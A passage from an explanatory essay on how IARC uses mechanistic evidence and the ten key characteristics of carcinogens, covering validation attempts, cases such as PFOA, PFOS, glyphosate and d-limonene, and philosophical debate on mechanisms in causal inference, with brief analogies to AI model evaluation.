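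For 45 of the 48 agents, there was also sufficient evidence of cancer in animals or humans, or limited evidence in humans. This agreement is hard to interpret as evidence that the key characteristics predict cancer well, because members who grade the mechanistic evidence may already know about the tumours, and chemicals that have caused tumours attract more mechanistic research. In a few cases, including arecoline (a compound in areca nut) and the industrial chemical PFOS, the mechanistic evidence alone determined the verdict, which was Group 2B each time. These verdicts are the most likely to be wrong if the characteristics are poor at distinguishing carcinogens from other agents.

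### Attempts to test the predictions

In 2018, Goodman, Lynch and Rhomberg responded to the review of eight meetings with a letter complaining that nobody had validated the key characteristics approach. The review seems at first to contain the kind of comparison they wanted. Most of the 16 agents those meetings placed in Group 1 or 2A had a broad literature covering several key characteristics. Of the 17 agents in Group 2B or 3, only the solvent 1-bromopropane had strong evidence of more than one.

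In their 2018 reply, Guyton and colleagues rightly declined to claim this as validation. Researchers had carried out very few mechanistic studies on most of the 17 agents, so we can infer little about the agents from the lack of evidence. Groups 2B and 3 are also not a set of harmless substances. And the panels had used the mechanistic evidence to place two agents, tetrabromobisphenol A and tetrachloroazobenzene, in Group 2A, so a comparison by group would be partly circular.

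The reply also rejects testing whether mechanistic evidence by itself can separate carcinogens from other agents, since IARC always considers it alongside studies of cancer in humans and animals. This objection is less convincing, because a panel that gives mechanistic evidence weight in a verdict assumes that it is informative, and researchers can measure how informative it is without proposing that anyone use it alone. Panels have also since placed agents in Group 2B on mechanistic evidence alone. The reply discloses that Smith, its senior author, has been a consultant and expert witness in US lawsuits about chemicals and disease.

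*How well can carcinogenicity be predicted by high throughput "characteristics of carcinogens" mechanistic data?* (Becker et al., 2017) tested whether results from ToxCast and the related programme Tox21 could separate substances that the EPA had judged to have the potential to cause cancer (the positives) from those it had judged not to pose a cancer hazard (the negatives). The study matched tests to characteristics using IARC's own assignments, which covered seven of the ten. It used both conventional statistics and machine learning, and repeated the analysis with a correction for dying cells, which tend to set off many tests at once whatever the chemical does at lower doses.

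The predictions were no better than chance, whether they used one characteristic or several combined. Becker and colleagues had little confidence in using these data to infer cancer hazard, and recommended organizing evidence around specific pathways instead.

The result is strong evidence against relying on those automated tests, but weaker evidence against the characteristics themselves, because a test may fail to measure the characteristic it stands for. Smith accepts that most of the newer laboratory methods do not measure the key characteristics directly, and IARC's panels have used the automated data mainly to support other evidence. Still, anyone who defends the characteristics this way needs to test them again with better measurements, and cannot treat them as having passed. The result also casts doubt on the panels' use of ToxCast to rule characteristics out.

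*A Novel Strategy to Predict Carcinogenicity of Antiparasitics* makes a much smaller comparison, covering about 19 drugs. It groups them by whether they cause cancer in rodents and shows how many in each group tested positive for genetic damage (genotoxicity), the only one of the ten characteristics it covers. The totals differ because not every drug had been through every test.

| Type of test | Positive among carcinogens | Positive among non-carcinogens |
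|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria (the Ames test) | 4 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Genetic damage in cells | 8 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| Genetic damage in live animals | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| DNA lesions, in cells or animals | 9 of 9 | 2 of 4 |

A positive Ames test was 3.6 times as common among the carcinogens as among the other drugs, so it would be a useful reason to suspect a drug, although the test missed six out of ten carcinogens. The tests in live animals were positive for eight of the ten carcinogens but also for seven of the eight non-carcinogens. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so a positive result was no evidence that a drug was carcinogenic. These ratios are very uncertain because there were so few drugs. One more positive Ames test among the nine non-carcinogens would have halved the 3.6.

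Even so, the comparison illustrates why "is genotoxic" may be too broad a category to have a single predictive value. *Mapping assays to the key characteristics of carcinogens to support decision-making* (Rigutto, McHale and colleagues, 2025) gives a biological reason. Cells can repair damaged DNA, but a mutation is permanent and passes to every daughter cell, so tests for mutations are more informative about cancer than tests for damage.

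Rigutto and colleagues built a public database that links each characteristic to the tests researchers have used to measure it. They found settled methods for electrophilicity, genotoxicity and oxidative stress, but continuing debate about which tests are good indicators of others, such as chronic inflammation. The database should help panels search the literature. However, its entries from the Monographs come from 24 chemicals, all in Group 1 or 2A, so like the original list it has no comparison group. The team also recorded any evidence of a characteristic, however weak.

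### The 2023 workshop

In July 2023 IARC convened a workshop in Lyon to review its experience with the ten characteristics. The workshop's technical report lists 29 scientists from eight countries as members, two of whom could not attend. The philosopher Jon Williamson and an employee of the pesticide manufacturer Bayer attended as observers.

The participants kept the list of ten characteristics and concentrated on the end-points under each one. They recommended that panels weight end-points according to how specific they are, how well they reflect the biological process in question, how closely research has tied them to cancer, what system they were measured in and how long the change lasts. For example, a brief rise in inflammatory markers is weaker evidence of chronic inflammation than a rise that persists or recurs. A chemical that binds to a receptor is more suspect if researchers can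 also show that the binding leads to effects that favour cancer.

One recommendation comes close to providing the missing validation. Some researchers measure a biological marker in healthy people and then follow them for years to see who develops cancer. The participants concluded that panels should consider the results of such studies, where they exist for an end-point, when grading the evidence. Because these studies include people who stay healthy, they can provide both halves of the likelihood ratio. But they show whether the marker predicts cancer in a person, which is not quite the same as showing that an agent that changes the marker will cause cancer. The participants also recognized that many end-points have not been studied this way.

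They discussed how findings on different characteristics fit together. Chronic inflammation can cause oxidative stress, which can damage DNA, and damage that the cell fails to repair can become a mutation. DeMarini and colleagues argue that such links make the overall case more plausible. The links do, but they also mean that the findings are not independent. If inflammation nearly always brings oxidative stress, a panel that has found inflammation learns little from also finding oxidative stress, and counting them as two characteristics would overstate the evidence. This is another reason to accept Smith's warning that the ten characteristics are not a checklist on which a certain score makes an agent a carcinogen.

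The participants said that computer models predicting a chemical's effects from its structure should have high sensitivity, meaning that they should miss few toxic chemicals. They agreed that such models can help predict individual end-points but cannot yet predict directly whether a chemical causes cancer in people. They also called for new automated tests that cover more of the ten characteristics, and for clearer evidence of what existing tests measure. The technical report did not change the written rules. It is guidance for future Working Groups, who still use their own judgement in the final weighing of the evidence.

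### How much weight the characteristics can bear

There is a strong case for using the list to organize evidence. Panels have applied it to about a hundred very different agents, and US agencies, including the EPA, now use it too. It helps reviewers search for the same things each time and see where research is missing. Smith and colleagues hoped that it would also reduce reliance on expert opinion. It has probably done so for finding and sorting studies, but not for judging what they show together.

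The evidence that the key characteristics can distinguish carcinogens from other chemicals is thin. Some genotoxicity tests do so to a useful degree, while others may hardly do so at all. For the ten characteristics as a whole, the only one of these studies with a substantial claim to test prediction found results no better than chance, but it used measurements that both sides now consider inadequate. The judgement that panels actually make, in which experts read the full literature and decide whether the evidence of a characteristic is strong, remains untested. Smith, a leading promoter of the approach, describes it as a tool for reviewing published research and says it is unclear whether scientists can use it to design tests for new chemicals.

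A proper test would give experts the mechanistic studies on both carcinogens and well-studied harmless substances, without the human and animal cancer data, and compare their grades with the known answers. Finding enough well-studied harmless substances is difficult because researchers seldom spend years on a chemical that nobody suspects of causing harm.

AI evaluators could make the same mistake by collecting internal features found in models with a dangerous capability and then treating any model with those features as suspect. They would need to check how often the features also appear in models without the capability. They should find comparison cases more easily than toxicologists do, because weaker models are plentiful, but they would have to choose models as similar as possible to the capable ones in other respects. Otherwise they could mistake a feature that merely marks a larger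 or newer model for a sign of danger.

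## Evaluations that mechanistic evidence raised or lowered

IARC used mechanistic evidence to move agents into Group 1 long before anyone drew up the ten key characteristics. In *The IARC Monographs, Integrating mechanistic evidence in cancer hazard identification*, Straif (2017), then head of the Monographs programme, listed the agents that had reached Group 1 with less than sufficient evidence of cancer in humans. The list has 13 entries, some of which cover several agents, and Group 1 then had 118 agents.

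### Ethylene oxide and TCDD

Ethylene oxide is a gas that hospitals and manufacturers use to sterilize equipment. In 1994 a Working Group had sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals but only limited evidence in humans, which would normally have led to Group 2A. The Working Group chose Group 1 because exposed workers' lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, showed chromosome damage that increased with the dose. Straif lists three measures of this damage: breaks and rearrangements in chromosomes, swaps of material between the two copies of a chromosome, and small fragments of DNA outside the cell nucleus.

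The dioxin TCDD started from the same two grades in 1997 and also went to Group 1, but for a different reason. TCDD binds to a protein called the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, which then changes the activity of many genes, rather than damaging DNA directly. The Working Group reasoned that this receptor works the same way in people as in the animals that had developed tumours. It also noted that heavily exposed people had about as much TCDD in their tissues as rats given doses that caused cancer.

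Researchers had observed damage in people exposed to ethylene oxide, whereas the argument for TCDD was mainly that the animal results should apply to humans. Today's integration table requires strong evidence of key characteristics in exposed humans, so the TCDD argument would be harder to fit into it. Later studies still supported the TCDD verdict. When IARC reviewed all of Group 1 in 2008 and 2009, it graded the human evidence sufficient for TCDD but still only limited for ethylene oxide.

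### Benzo[a]pyrene and two related chemicals

Benzo[a]pyrene forms when coal, wood or tobacco burns. People inhale it along with many other chemicals, so its effect on cancer is very hard to study separately. In 2005 a Working Group evaluated it together with several similar chemicals, including dibenz[a,h]anthracene and benz[a]anthracene. All three had inadequate evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals, so under the two-step procedure of the time each had a preliminary verdict of 2B. Straif describes what the mechanistic evidence then added.

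| | Benzo[a]pyrene | Dibenz[a,h]anthracene | Benz[a]anthracene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main mechanism in animals | Strong evidence | Moderate evidence | Moderate evidence |
| Findings in human cells | Bonds to DNA in lung and breast cells | Bonds to DNA in skin cells, in a pattern like that in mice | None listed |
| Findings in exposed people | Bonds to DNA in coke-oven workers and chimney sweeps; mutations in the gene *K-ras* | None listed | None listed |
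| Final verdict | Group 1 | Group 2A | Group 2B |

The body converts benzo[a]pyrene into highly reactive molecules that bond to DNA. The resulting DNA adducts can cause mutations in *K-ras* and *TP53*, two genes that often mutate in cancer. Researchers had found such mutations in lung tumours from mice and people, including non-smokers exposed to coal smoke.

The adducts are better evidence against benzo[a]pyrene than the mutations, because an adduct contains a piece of the chemical that formed it. Researchers can therefore attribute an adduct to benzo[a]pyrene even in a worker who breathes a mixture. A *K-ras* mutation in someone exposed to coal smoke could have come from something else in the smoke.

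The three chemicals ended up in three different groups because researchers had traced the mechanism further towards humans for some than for others. That is a good reason to be more confident about benzo[a]pyrene, but a weaker reason to be less worried about benz[a]anthracene, since an empty cell in the table may only mean that nobody had looked.

Mechanistic evidence also raised the classification of aristolochic acid, which occurs in the *Aristolochia* plants used in some herbal remedies. In one study, 18 of 39 patients who had taken such remedies and developed end-stage kidney disease had cancers of the urinary tract. In 2002 a Working Group put the remedies in Group 1 but the acid in Group 2A, because the studies of patients could not show which ingredient was responsible. By 2008 researchers had found DNA adducts of the acid and a characteristic type of mutation in *TP53*. The next Working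 Group concluded that the acid was the carcinogen in the remedies and moved it to Group 1.

### PFOA and PFOS

Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid (PFOS) are industrial chemicals that repel both water and grease. Manufacturers have used them in stain-resistant carpets and food packaging, and PFOS also in firefighting foam. They barely break down in the environment, and people take years to excrete them. In November 2023 a Working Group of 30 scientists from 11 countries evaluated both. It gave these grades in IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025):

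| | PFOA | PFOS |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in humans | Limited (kidney and testis) | Inadequate |
| Cancer in animals | Sufficient | Limited |
| Mechanistic evidence | Strong, in exposed humans | Strong, in exposed humans |
| Verdict | Group 1 | Group 2B |

The mechanistic grades were the same because the panel found the same two characteristics in people exposed to either chemical. One was epigenetic alteration. The panel's own summary, *Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid* (Zahm, Bonde and colleagues, 2023), describes many studies that measured PFOA in mothers' blood and DNA methylation in their children. Methylation is the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, which can change how active a gene is. The children's methylation varied with their mothers' PFOA levels, and one large study found that some of the differences lasted from birth to adolescence.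 Other studies found changes in microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, including some linked to cancer.

The other characteristic was immunosuppression. In several populations, people with more PFOA or PFOS in their blood had more infections and a weaker response to vaccines. Experiments supported both findings. For example, human immune cells exposed to PFOA multiplied less and produced fewer signaling molecules.

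IARC graded the animal evidence as sufficient for PFOA but not for PFOS because only the PFOA study found a clear increase in tumours in both sexes. Male rats that ate PFOA developed tumours of the liver and pancreas, and females developed cancer of the uterus. In the PFOS study, only the females had a clear increase, in liver tumours. Both studies followed the official standard for laboratory quality, and under IARC's rules a single study of that quality can count as sufficient evidence if it finds tumours in both sexes.

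This rule makes some sense because a chance excess of tumours in one sex is unlikely to recur in the other. But the male and female rats in one study share a strain, a laboratory and a diet, so they are a weaker check than a second study would be. For PFOA, the tumour findings in the two sexes overlapped only in the pancreas, where tumours in females rose with dose.

The integration table shows how much each piece of evidence mattered. The table below changes one grade at a time and leaves the others as they were.

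| If the panel had found that... | PFOA | PFOS |
|---|---|---|
| the mechanistic evidence was strong only in human cells | Group 2A | Group 2B |
| the mechanistic evidence was not strong at all | Group 2A | Group 3 |
| PFOA caused tumours in only one sex | Group 2A | – |
| PFOS caused tumours in both sexes | – | Group 1 |

PFOA would have been in Group 2A with no strong mechanistic evidence, or with strong evidence only from human cells. The findings in exposed people therefore raised it one group, to Group 1. For PFOS, the source of the mechanistic evidence made no difference, because strong evidence from any source can place an agent in Group 2B. But if tumours had also increased in male rats, the panel could have moved PFOS up two groups, to Group 1.

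This also helps explain why PFOA moved from Group 2B in 2014 to Group 1. The human evidence was limited in 2014, as it is now, and for the same two cancers. A later rat study by the US National Toxicology Program found tumours in both sexes, which by itself would have been enough for Group 2A. The mechanistic findings in exposed people raised PFOA to Group 1. It is one of 24 agents added to Group 1 since the review of 2008 and 2009. IARC reports that for most of them, key evidence came from studies of either cancer or mechanisms in exposed people.

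### Were the PFOA and PFOS verdicts overstated?

*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), a commentary in a toxicology journal, argues that the panel overstated the evidence on both chemicals and describes the studies of cancer in humans as weak and inconsistent. The panel largely shared this view of the human studies and did not base either verdict on them. It called the PFOA results "somewhat inconsistent".

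The commentary also objects that benign tumours accounted for the significant results in rats. This is fair for the PFOS study but less fair for PFOA, because the uterine tumours were malignant and malignant liver tumours in males rose with dose. IARC's rules let a panel count benign and malignant tumours together where appropriate. A stricter panel might have called the PFOA evidence limited, which would have put PFOA in Group 2A. The PFOS verdict would have been the same, since it did not depend on the tumours.

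The most serious objection in the commentary is that IARC used the key characteristics as a checklist to raise both verdicts, without considering the mechanistic evidence's quality, relevance, or external validity, meaning whether the results hold outside the conditions of the study. This overstates how loose the rules are, because a panel has to find consistent results across different systems before it can grade the evidence strong. The main findings also came from people with ordinary or occupational exposure, so nobody had to extrapolate them from rats.

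The objection about relevance is much stronger. Severe immune suppression, as in people with HIV or transplant patients on cyclosporin, causes cancer, but a somewhat weaker response to a vaccine may be too small an effect to do so. Zahm and colleagues consider the methylation findings highly relevant because they "might influence human cancer susceptibility". That possibility is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show that the changes lead to tumours. Follow-up studies of the kind discussed at the 2023 workshop would be better evidence.

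A further problem is that mechanistic studies of exposed people are observational, so chance, bias and confounding can affect a study of antibodies just as they affect a study of tumours. Many people also have both PFOA and PFOS in their blood, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

These doubts matter most for PFOS, which would have been in Group 3 without the mechanistic evidence, whereas PFOA would still have been in Group 2A. "Possibly carcinogenic" seems a defensible label for PFOS, given the tumours in female rats and the consistent findings in people. Group 1 for PFOA is more debatable, since nobody has measured how well these two findings predict cancer.

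### Three chemicals and cannabis in 2026

In March 2026 an IARC Working Group evaluated three industrial chemicals: the flame retardant tris(chloropropyl) phosphate (TCPP); butyraldehyde, which manufacturers use to make other chemicals and some flavourings; and the curing agent cumyl hydroperoxide. The human evidence was inadequate for all three (IARC, 2026).

| | Cancer in animals | Strong mechanistic evidence from | Verdict |
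|---|---|---|---|
| TCPP | Sufficient | Human cells and experimental systems | Group 2A |
| Butyraldehyde | Sufficient | Experimental systems only | Group 2B |
| Cumyl hydroperoxide | Limited | Human cells and experimental systems | Group 2B |

Mechanistic evidence decided the verdict on TCPP, which damaged DNA and caused oxidative stress in cells taken directly from people. Butyraldehyde had the same grades as TCPP for cancer evidence in humans and animals, but the strong evidence about its mechanism came from rodents. Evidence from human cells was only supporting, so IARC left butyraldehyde one group lower.

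The animal evidence was also more extensive for TCPP, which caused tumours in both sexes of rats and mice, whereas butyraldehyde caused them only in rats. But both sets of results count as sufficient, and the table makes no distinction above that level. The verdicts differ only because of the evidence from human cells, and a few more experiments on such cells might move butyraldehyde to Group 2A.

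Cumyl hydroperoxide also had strong evidence from human cells, including of DNA damage, but it caused tumours in only one sex of one species. Like PFOS, it reached Group 2B on mechanistic evidence alone.

The verdict on cannabis smoking later in the year probably also depended on mechanistic evidence. IARC's reasons for choosing Group 2A, as reported by Europa Press, do not include tumours in animals. The human evidence was only limited, so if the animal evidence was less than sufficient, cannabis smoking would have been in Group 2B without the mechanistic findings. In an interview for *Fumar cannabis es “probablemente cancerígeno”, según una nueva revisión de la OMS* (Cazeneuve, 2026), the oncologist Diego Kaen said that more research was needed on how the risk varies with dose and years of use.

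### Kidney tumours in rats: *d*-limonene and beta-myrcene

*d*-Limonene gives oranges and lemons much of their smell. It causes kidney tumours in male rats, and in 1999 IARC considered the animal evidence sufficient. It still put *d*-limonene in Group 3, because it concluded that the tumours arise in a way that cannot happen in people:

1. The liver of a male rat makes large amounts of a protein called α2u-globulin, which passes through the kidneys.
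2. A breakdown product of *d*-limonene binds to this protein, and kidney cells then have trouble digesting it.
3. The protein builds up in the cells and kills some of them.
4. The surviving cells divide to replace the dead ones. Because this goes on for most of the rat's life, there are many more chances for a tumour to start.

People do not make α2u-globulin, so the process cannot begin in them. But many chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats, and manufacturers have an interest in attributing all of these tumours to α2u-globulin. IARC therefore uses seven criteria to decide whether the protein is responsible. Straif shows how a Working Group applied them in 2017 to beta-myrcene, another plant compound, found in hops.

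| Criterion | Did beta-myrcene meet it? |
|---|---|
| Only male rats develop the kidney disease and tumours | No, females did too |
| The kidneys go through the typical sequence of changes | Yes |
| The protein that builds up is α2u-globulin | Yes |
| The chemical or a breakdown product binds reversibly to the protein | No |
| Cells in the outer part of the kidney keep dividing faster than normal | No |
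| Tumours and the typical kidney changes vary with dose in a similar way | No |
| The chemical is not genotoxic | Yes |

Beta-myrcene caused α2u-globulin to build up, but this mechanism could not explain all the tumours, because female rats also developed them and make very little of the protein. A panel that asked only whether the mechanism was present could have dismissed the tumours. The Working Group did not, and it placed beta-myrcene in Group 2B.

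A harmless explanation for the tumours meets the criteria only if it accounts for which animals develop them and at what doses, and if the chemical has no other obvious way of causing cancer. A missing experiment counts against the manufacturer. An AI developer that wants to set aside a worrying test result because of something found inside the model could have to meet similar criteria, written before anyone has seen the result.

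### Bladder tumours in rats: saccharin and melamine

The artificial sweetener saccharin had been in Group 2B because its sodium salt causes bladder tumours in rats. In 1999 IARC moved it to Group 3. Saccharin itself does not react with DNA. Large amounts of sodium saccharin in a rat's diet cause crystals containing calcium phosphate to form in its urine. The crystals injure the bladder lining, which keeps regrowing, and tumours eventually develop. IARC judged that this does not happen in people because human urine has a different composition.

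The same 1999 volume put melamine, an ingredient of hard plastics, in Group 3 despite sufficient evidence in animals. Melamine also caused bladder tumours in male rats without reacting with DNA, and only when stones formed in the bladder. In 2008, many Chinese infants drank formula that producers had adulterated with melamine. Some developed inflamed kidneys, as well as kidney and bladder stones made mainly of melamine and uric acid. In 2017, a new Working Group moved melamine up to Group 2B.

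The first panel was right about how melamine causes tumours in rats, but later evidence showed that people also form stones if they swallow enough melamine. A finding that a mechanism requires certain conditions is reassuring only while nobody meets them. The *d*-limonene finding is stronger than the melamine one because the mechanism depends on a protein that people lack, so it can't operate in them at any dose.

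A sound explanation of one kind of tumour can leave open whether an agent causes other kinds. In 1999 IARC put the weedkiller atrazine in Group 3 because it concluded that a hormonal mechanism behind mammary tumours in one strain of rat does not apply to people. By 2025 there was limited evidence linking atrazine to a type of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people. IARC (2025) places atrazine in Group 2A because this human evidence is enough when combined with either the animal evidence or the strong mechanistic evidence from experimental systems.

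### Glyphosate

In 2015 an IARC Working Group placed glyphosate, the world's most widely used pesticide, in Group 2A. The European Food Safety Authority, the European Chemicals Agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that it was not carcinogenic. IARC graded the human evidence as limited, for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and the animal evidence as sufficient. It also found strong evidence that glyphosate is genotoxic and induces oxidative stress. The European agencies disagreed with both findings.

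The mechanistic evidence did not raise IARC's verdict, because limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals were already enough for Group 2A. In *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions*, Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022) conclude that the disagreement with the regulators was more about the animal studies, and especially about statistics. Their account favours IARC, and Straif is a co-author.

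Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice increasing doses of a chemical, starting from zero, and find 0, 1, 2 and 4 tumours. A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the undosed mice. For the top dose, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for significance. A trend test checks whether tumours increase with dose across all four groups. Chance alone would produce a trend this strong only about 1% or 2% of the time, so this result is significant.

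According to Chartres and colleagues, EFSA and the EPA dismissed some positive trends partly because no pairwise comparison was significant. Under the EPA's guidelines, a significant result on either a trend test or a pairwise comparison is enough to reject chance as the explanation. The two agencies also discounted results in which tumours did not rise steadily with each increase in dose. Both practices make it easier to miss a real effect, and the criticism of the EPA for departing from its guidelines is convincing. But accepting either test makes false alarms more likely, particularly when researchers check dozens of organs in many studies.

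The agencies also had somewhat different evidence. IARC uses only publicly available reports, while the regulators also used unpublished studies and summaries. The regulators sometimes discounted an increase in tumours because the number fell within the range seen in undosed animals from earlier experiments. IARC considers this generally inappropriate when the increase is significant compared with undosed animals in the same study.

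IARC and the regulators would still have reached different verdicts on glyphosate if they had agreed about the animal studies. If IARC had accepted the regulators' view of those studies but kept its other grades, today's table would still give Group 2A, because limited evidence in humans and strong mechanistic evidence are enough. If it had also accepted the European view of the mechanism, glyphosate would have gone to Group 2B. A panel would also have to downgrade the human evidence to reach Group 3.

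The EPA and most other national regulators still reject IARC's conclusion on glyphosate, according to Legal Newsline's *U.S. govt denounces WHO agency whose work fuels lawsuits*. In June 2026, the US State Department and Department of Health and Human Services called IARC's reports "politicized" in a joint statement and accused the agency of blurring the line between hazard and risk. But Chartres and colleagues rule out the difference between hazard and risk as a main cause of the glyphosate dispute, because the agencies disagreed about whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all.

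## Whether knowing a mechanism helps to show that an effect exists

When IARC raises or lowers a verdict because of mechanistic evidence, it assumes that finding out how an agent might cause cancer helps to show whether it does. Some philosophers and doctors doubt this because medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a convincing mechanism.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a causal claim in medicine, scientists need both evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and evidence of a mechanism that explains the correlation. They cited IARC's practice in support. Other philosophers named their claim the Russo–Williamson thesis, and its developed form is called Evidential Pluralism.

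A correlation is not enough to show that one thing causes another, because it may come from chance, bias or confounding. Knowing a mechanism is not enough either, because the same cause may set off a second mechanism that cancels the first, which philosophers call masking. Suppose a chemical damages DNA but also makes cells repair DNA faster, so that exposed people get no more cancer than anyone else. A toxicologist who knew only about the damage would wrongly predict that the chemical raises cancer rates.

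Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, conclude that the thesis requires scientists to establish both the correlation and the mechanism, not just to have some evidence of each. If the evidence of a mechanism is weak, confounding could still explain the correlation, and if the evidence of a correlation is weak, other mechanisms could still mask the effect. A later version of the thesis says only that scientists "normally" need to establish both.

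IARC does not always seem to meet this standard. In 2015 it put processed meat in Group 1 based on human studies alone. Wilde and Parkkinen reply that evidence of a mechanism need not come from a laboratory. Many studies in different populations had linked processed meat to bowel cancer, and most of the Working Group thought chance, bias and confounding were unlikely explanations. If none of these explains the link, processed meat must cause cancer somehow, so a mechanism exists even if nobody can describe it.

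Williamson sets out these relationships in a diagram. The claim that A causes B depends on two others, that A and B are correlated and that some mechanism links them. Evidence can reach those two claims by several routes:

- Studies that measure A and B together support the correlation.
- If those studies are good and consistent enough, they also support the existence of a mechanism.
- Mechanistic studies support particular features of a mechanism, such as DNA damage, and these features support the existence of a mechanism as a whole.
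- The same features give some support to the correlation, though studies of A and B together usually provide more.

On this view, mechanistic studies provide evidence about *whether* A causes B, as well as *how*, because a mechanism distinguishes a causal connection from a coincidence. This evidence matters most when studies in humans find a correlation but cannot rule out confounding.

Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, agrees that a general causal claim, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", asserts that some underlying mechanism exists. But he denies that researchers have to identify the mechanism before they can accept the claim. Elsewhere he calls discovering mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" for inferring causes.

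The reply about processed meat narrows the disagreement between the two sides. If good studies in humans can establish that a mechanism exists, the thesis never requires anyone to run a mechanistic experiment. The two sides still disagree about how far mechanistic studies can make up for poor or missing studies in humans.

### How plausible mechanisms have misled doctors

The evidence-based medicine movement ranks randomized trials well above reasoning from mechanisms. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) gives a well-known example of why. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats. Doctors believed these could lead to sudden death, so they expected drugs meant to suppress them to save lives. Researchers randomly assigned 1,827 patients to one of three of these drugs or a placebo. They stopped the drugs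 after ten months because too many patients were dying. Irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest had killed 4.5% of patients on two of the drugs, compared with 1.2% on the placebo. The drugs had set off a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected.

There are many similar cases. Doctors once advised parents to lay babies on their fronts to stop them choking on vomit. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* notes that this position caused deaths through other mechanisms, perhaps including blocked breathing when a baby's face lay against a pillow. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* recounts the false prediction that oestrogens would reduce deaths from heart disease because they lower blood lipids.

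Howick and colleagues draw several lessons from such failures. Researchers rarely know all the mechanisms that a treatment affects. Findings from tightly controlled conditions may not hold in patients. In the laboratory, for example, the herbal remedy St John's wort activates enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, but a clinical study found no fall in patients' levels of certain steroids. Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically, as when epilepsy drugs cause seizures or antidepressants worsen depression.

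A large randomized trial avoids much of this. Because chance decides who gets the drug, the two groups should be similar in other respects, including ones nobody has thought of. If more patients survive on the drug, doctors have good reason to believe it works, even if they don't know why.

These examples are a strong case against relying on a mechanism alone, but Russo and Williamson reject that too. Before the trial, nobody had shown that patients on the heart drugs lived longer, so a trial would also have been needed under their thesis. The examples are a bigger problem for IARC, which can put an agent in Group 2B because of mechanistic evidence alone. But Group 2B means only "possibly carcinogenic", which is a much weaker conclusion than that a drug saves lives.

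The examples also show only that mechanistic reasoning can fail, not how often, because critics chose them for their wrong predictions. Measuring its reliability would require counting the correct predictions too, just as testing the key characteristics requires harmless chemicals for comparison.

In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), including Williamson, defend Evidential Pluralism against the charge that mechanistic studies are of low quality. They argue that "mechanistic" describes what a study investigates, not how well it is designed. Some mechanistic studies are randomized trials. They add that mechanistic studies and studies of correlation tend to have different biases, so agreement between them should increase confidence.

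That is true when the biases are different. An experiment on human cells does not share the confounding in a study of factory workers. But if researchers measure DNA damage in the same workers, heavy smoking could explain both the damage and the cancers. So the evidence that IARC's table favours most, which comes from exposed humans, is also the most likely to share the weaknesses of the cancer studies.

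Another criticism, from Howick, is that giving mechanisms more weight helps drug companies, which can promote a plausible mechanism before anyone has shown that patients benefit. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Bennett Holman attributes the failure in the heart drug case to massive bias from industry sponsorship, and so denies that it is a good reason to prefer statistical evidence to mechanistic evidence. Howick and Holman could both be right, since a company has reason to promote whichever kind of evidence suits it.

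Better experiments can remove some of the doubts. *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* recommends testing each key feature of a mechanism in several kinds of tissue and several species. Researchers should show that both strengthening and blocking the feature change the outcome, at concentrations that could occur in the body. These tests would distinguish a real mechanism from one that is only plausible, but they could still miss a second mechanism that cancels the first.

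Howick and colleagues do accept that knowing a mechanism is sometimes useful, especially as a warning. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have weaker livers, so doctors could have predicted the danger.

### From animals to people

IARC often has good evidence that an agent causes cancer in animals and needs to know whether it also does so in people. Mechanistic evidence seems well suited to this, but the philosopher Daniel Steel identified a difficulty that he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in rats and people, researchers have to know how it works in people, and if they already know that, they may not need the evidence from rats.

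Steel's solution is to compare only the steps where the species are most likely to differ. He uses the mould toxin aflatoxin B1 as an example. Mice, rats and people all convert it into the same first product. Mice then neutralize this product very effectively, but rats and people do not, so rats are the better guide to the danger for people.

Howick and colleagues object that the rat studies were redundant because both comparisons used human data, and that one of the human studies tested only blood samples and did not look at disease. These objections conflict, because blood samples can show how people process aflatoxin without showing whether they get cancer, and the rat studies provide the missing information about tumours.

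Wilde and Parkkinen use a similar argument to explain how IARC could put benzo[a]pyrene in Group 1 without adequate evidence of cancer in humans. They argue that the Working Group extrapolated the correlation from animals to humans because they share the relevant mechanisms. The extrapolation is more plausible because benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in eight species with quite different bodies, so the tumours are unlikely to be due to a quirk of one species. This is a good argument, though it does not address features that all the experiments might share, such as high doses.

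Leuridan and Weber (2011), in *The IARC and Mechanistic Evidence*, argue that IARC should have demanded more mechanistic evidence. They raise three problems:

- Studies in humans may not rule out confounding.
- A link between an agent and cancer may not be stable over time.
- Results from animals may not apply to people.

They argue that panels should use mechanistic evidence to help exclude confounding, even when human studies look strong. They want IARC to re-evaluate its existing verdicts step by step rather than throw them out.

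The 2019 revision did not adopt this reform, since sufficient evidence in humans still leads to Group 1 whatever the mechanistic grade. The processed meat case suggests that the reform is not always needed, because studies in humans can sometimes rule out confounding themselves. A strict requirement could also keep an agent out of Group 1 while it was causing cancer in large numbers of people, because nobody had worked out how. It seems better to require mechanistic evidence only where confounding is a serious possibility, and IARC's rules already allow for this by grading such human evidence as limited.

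### Styrene and its oxide

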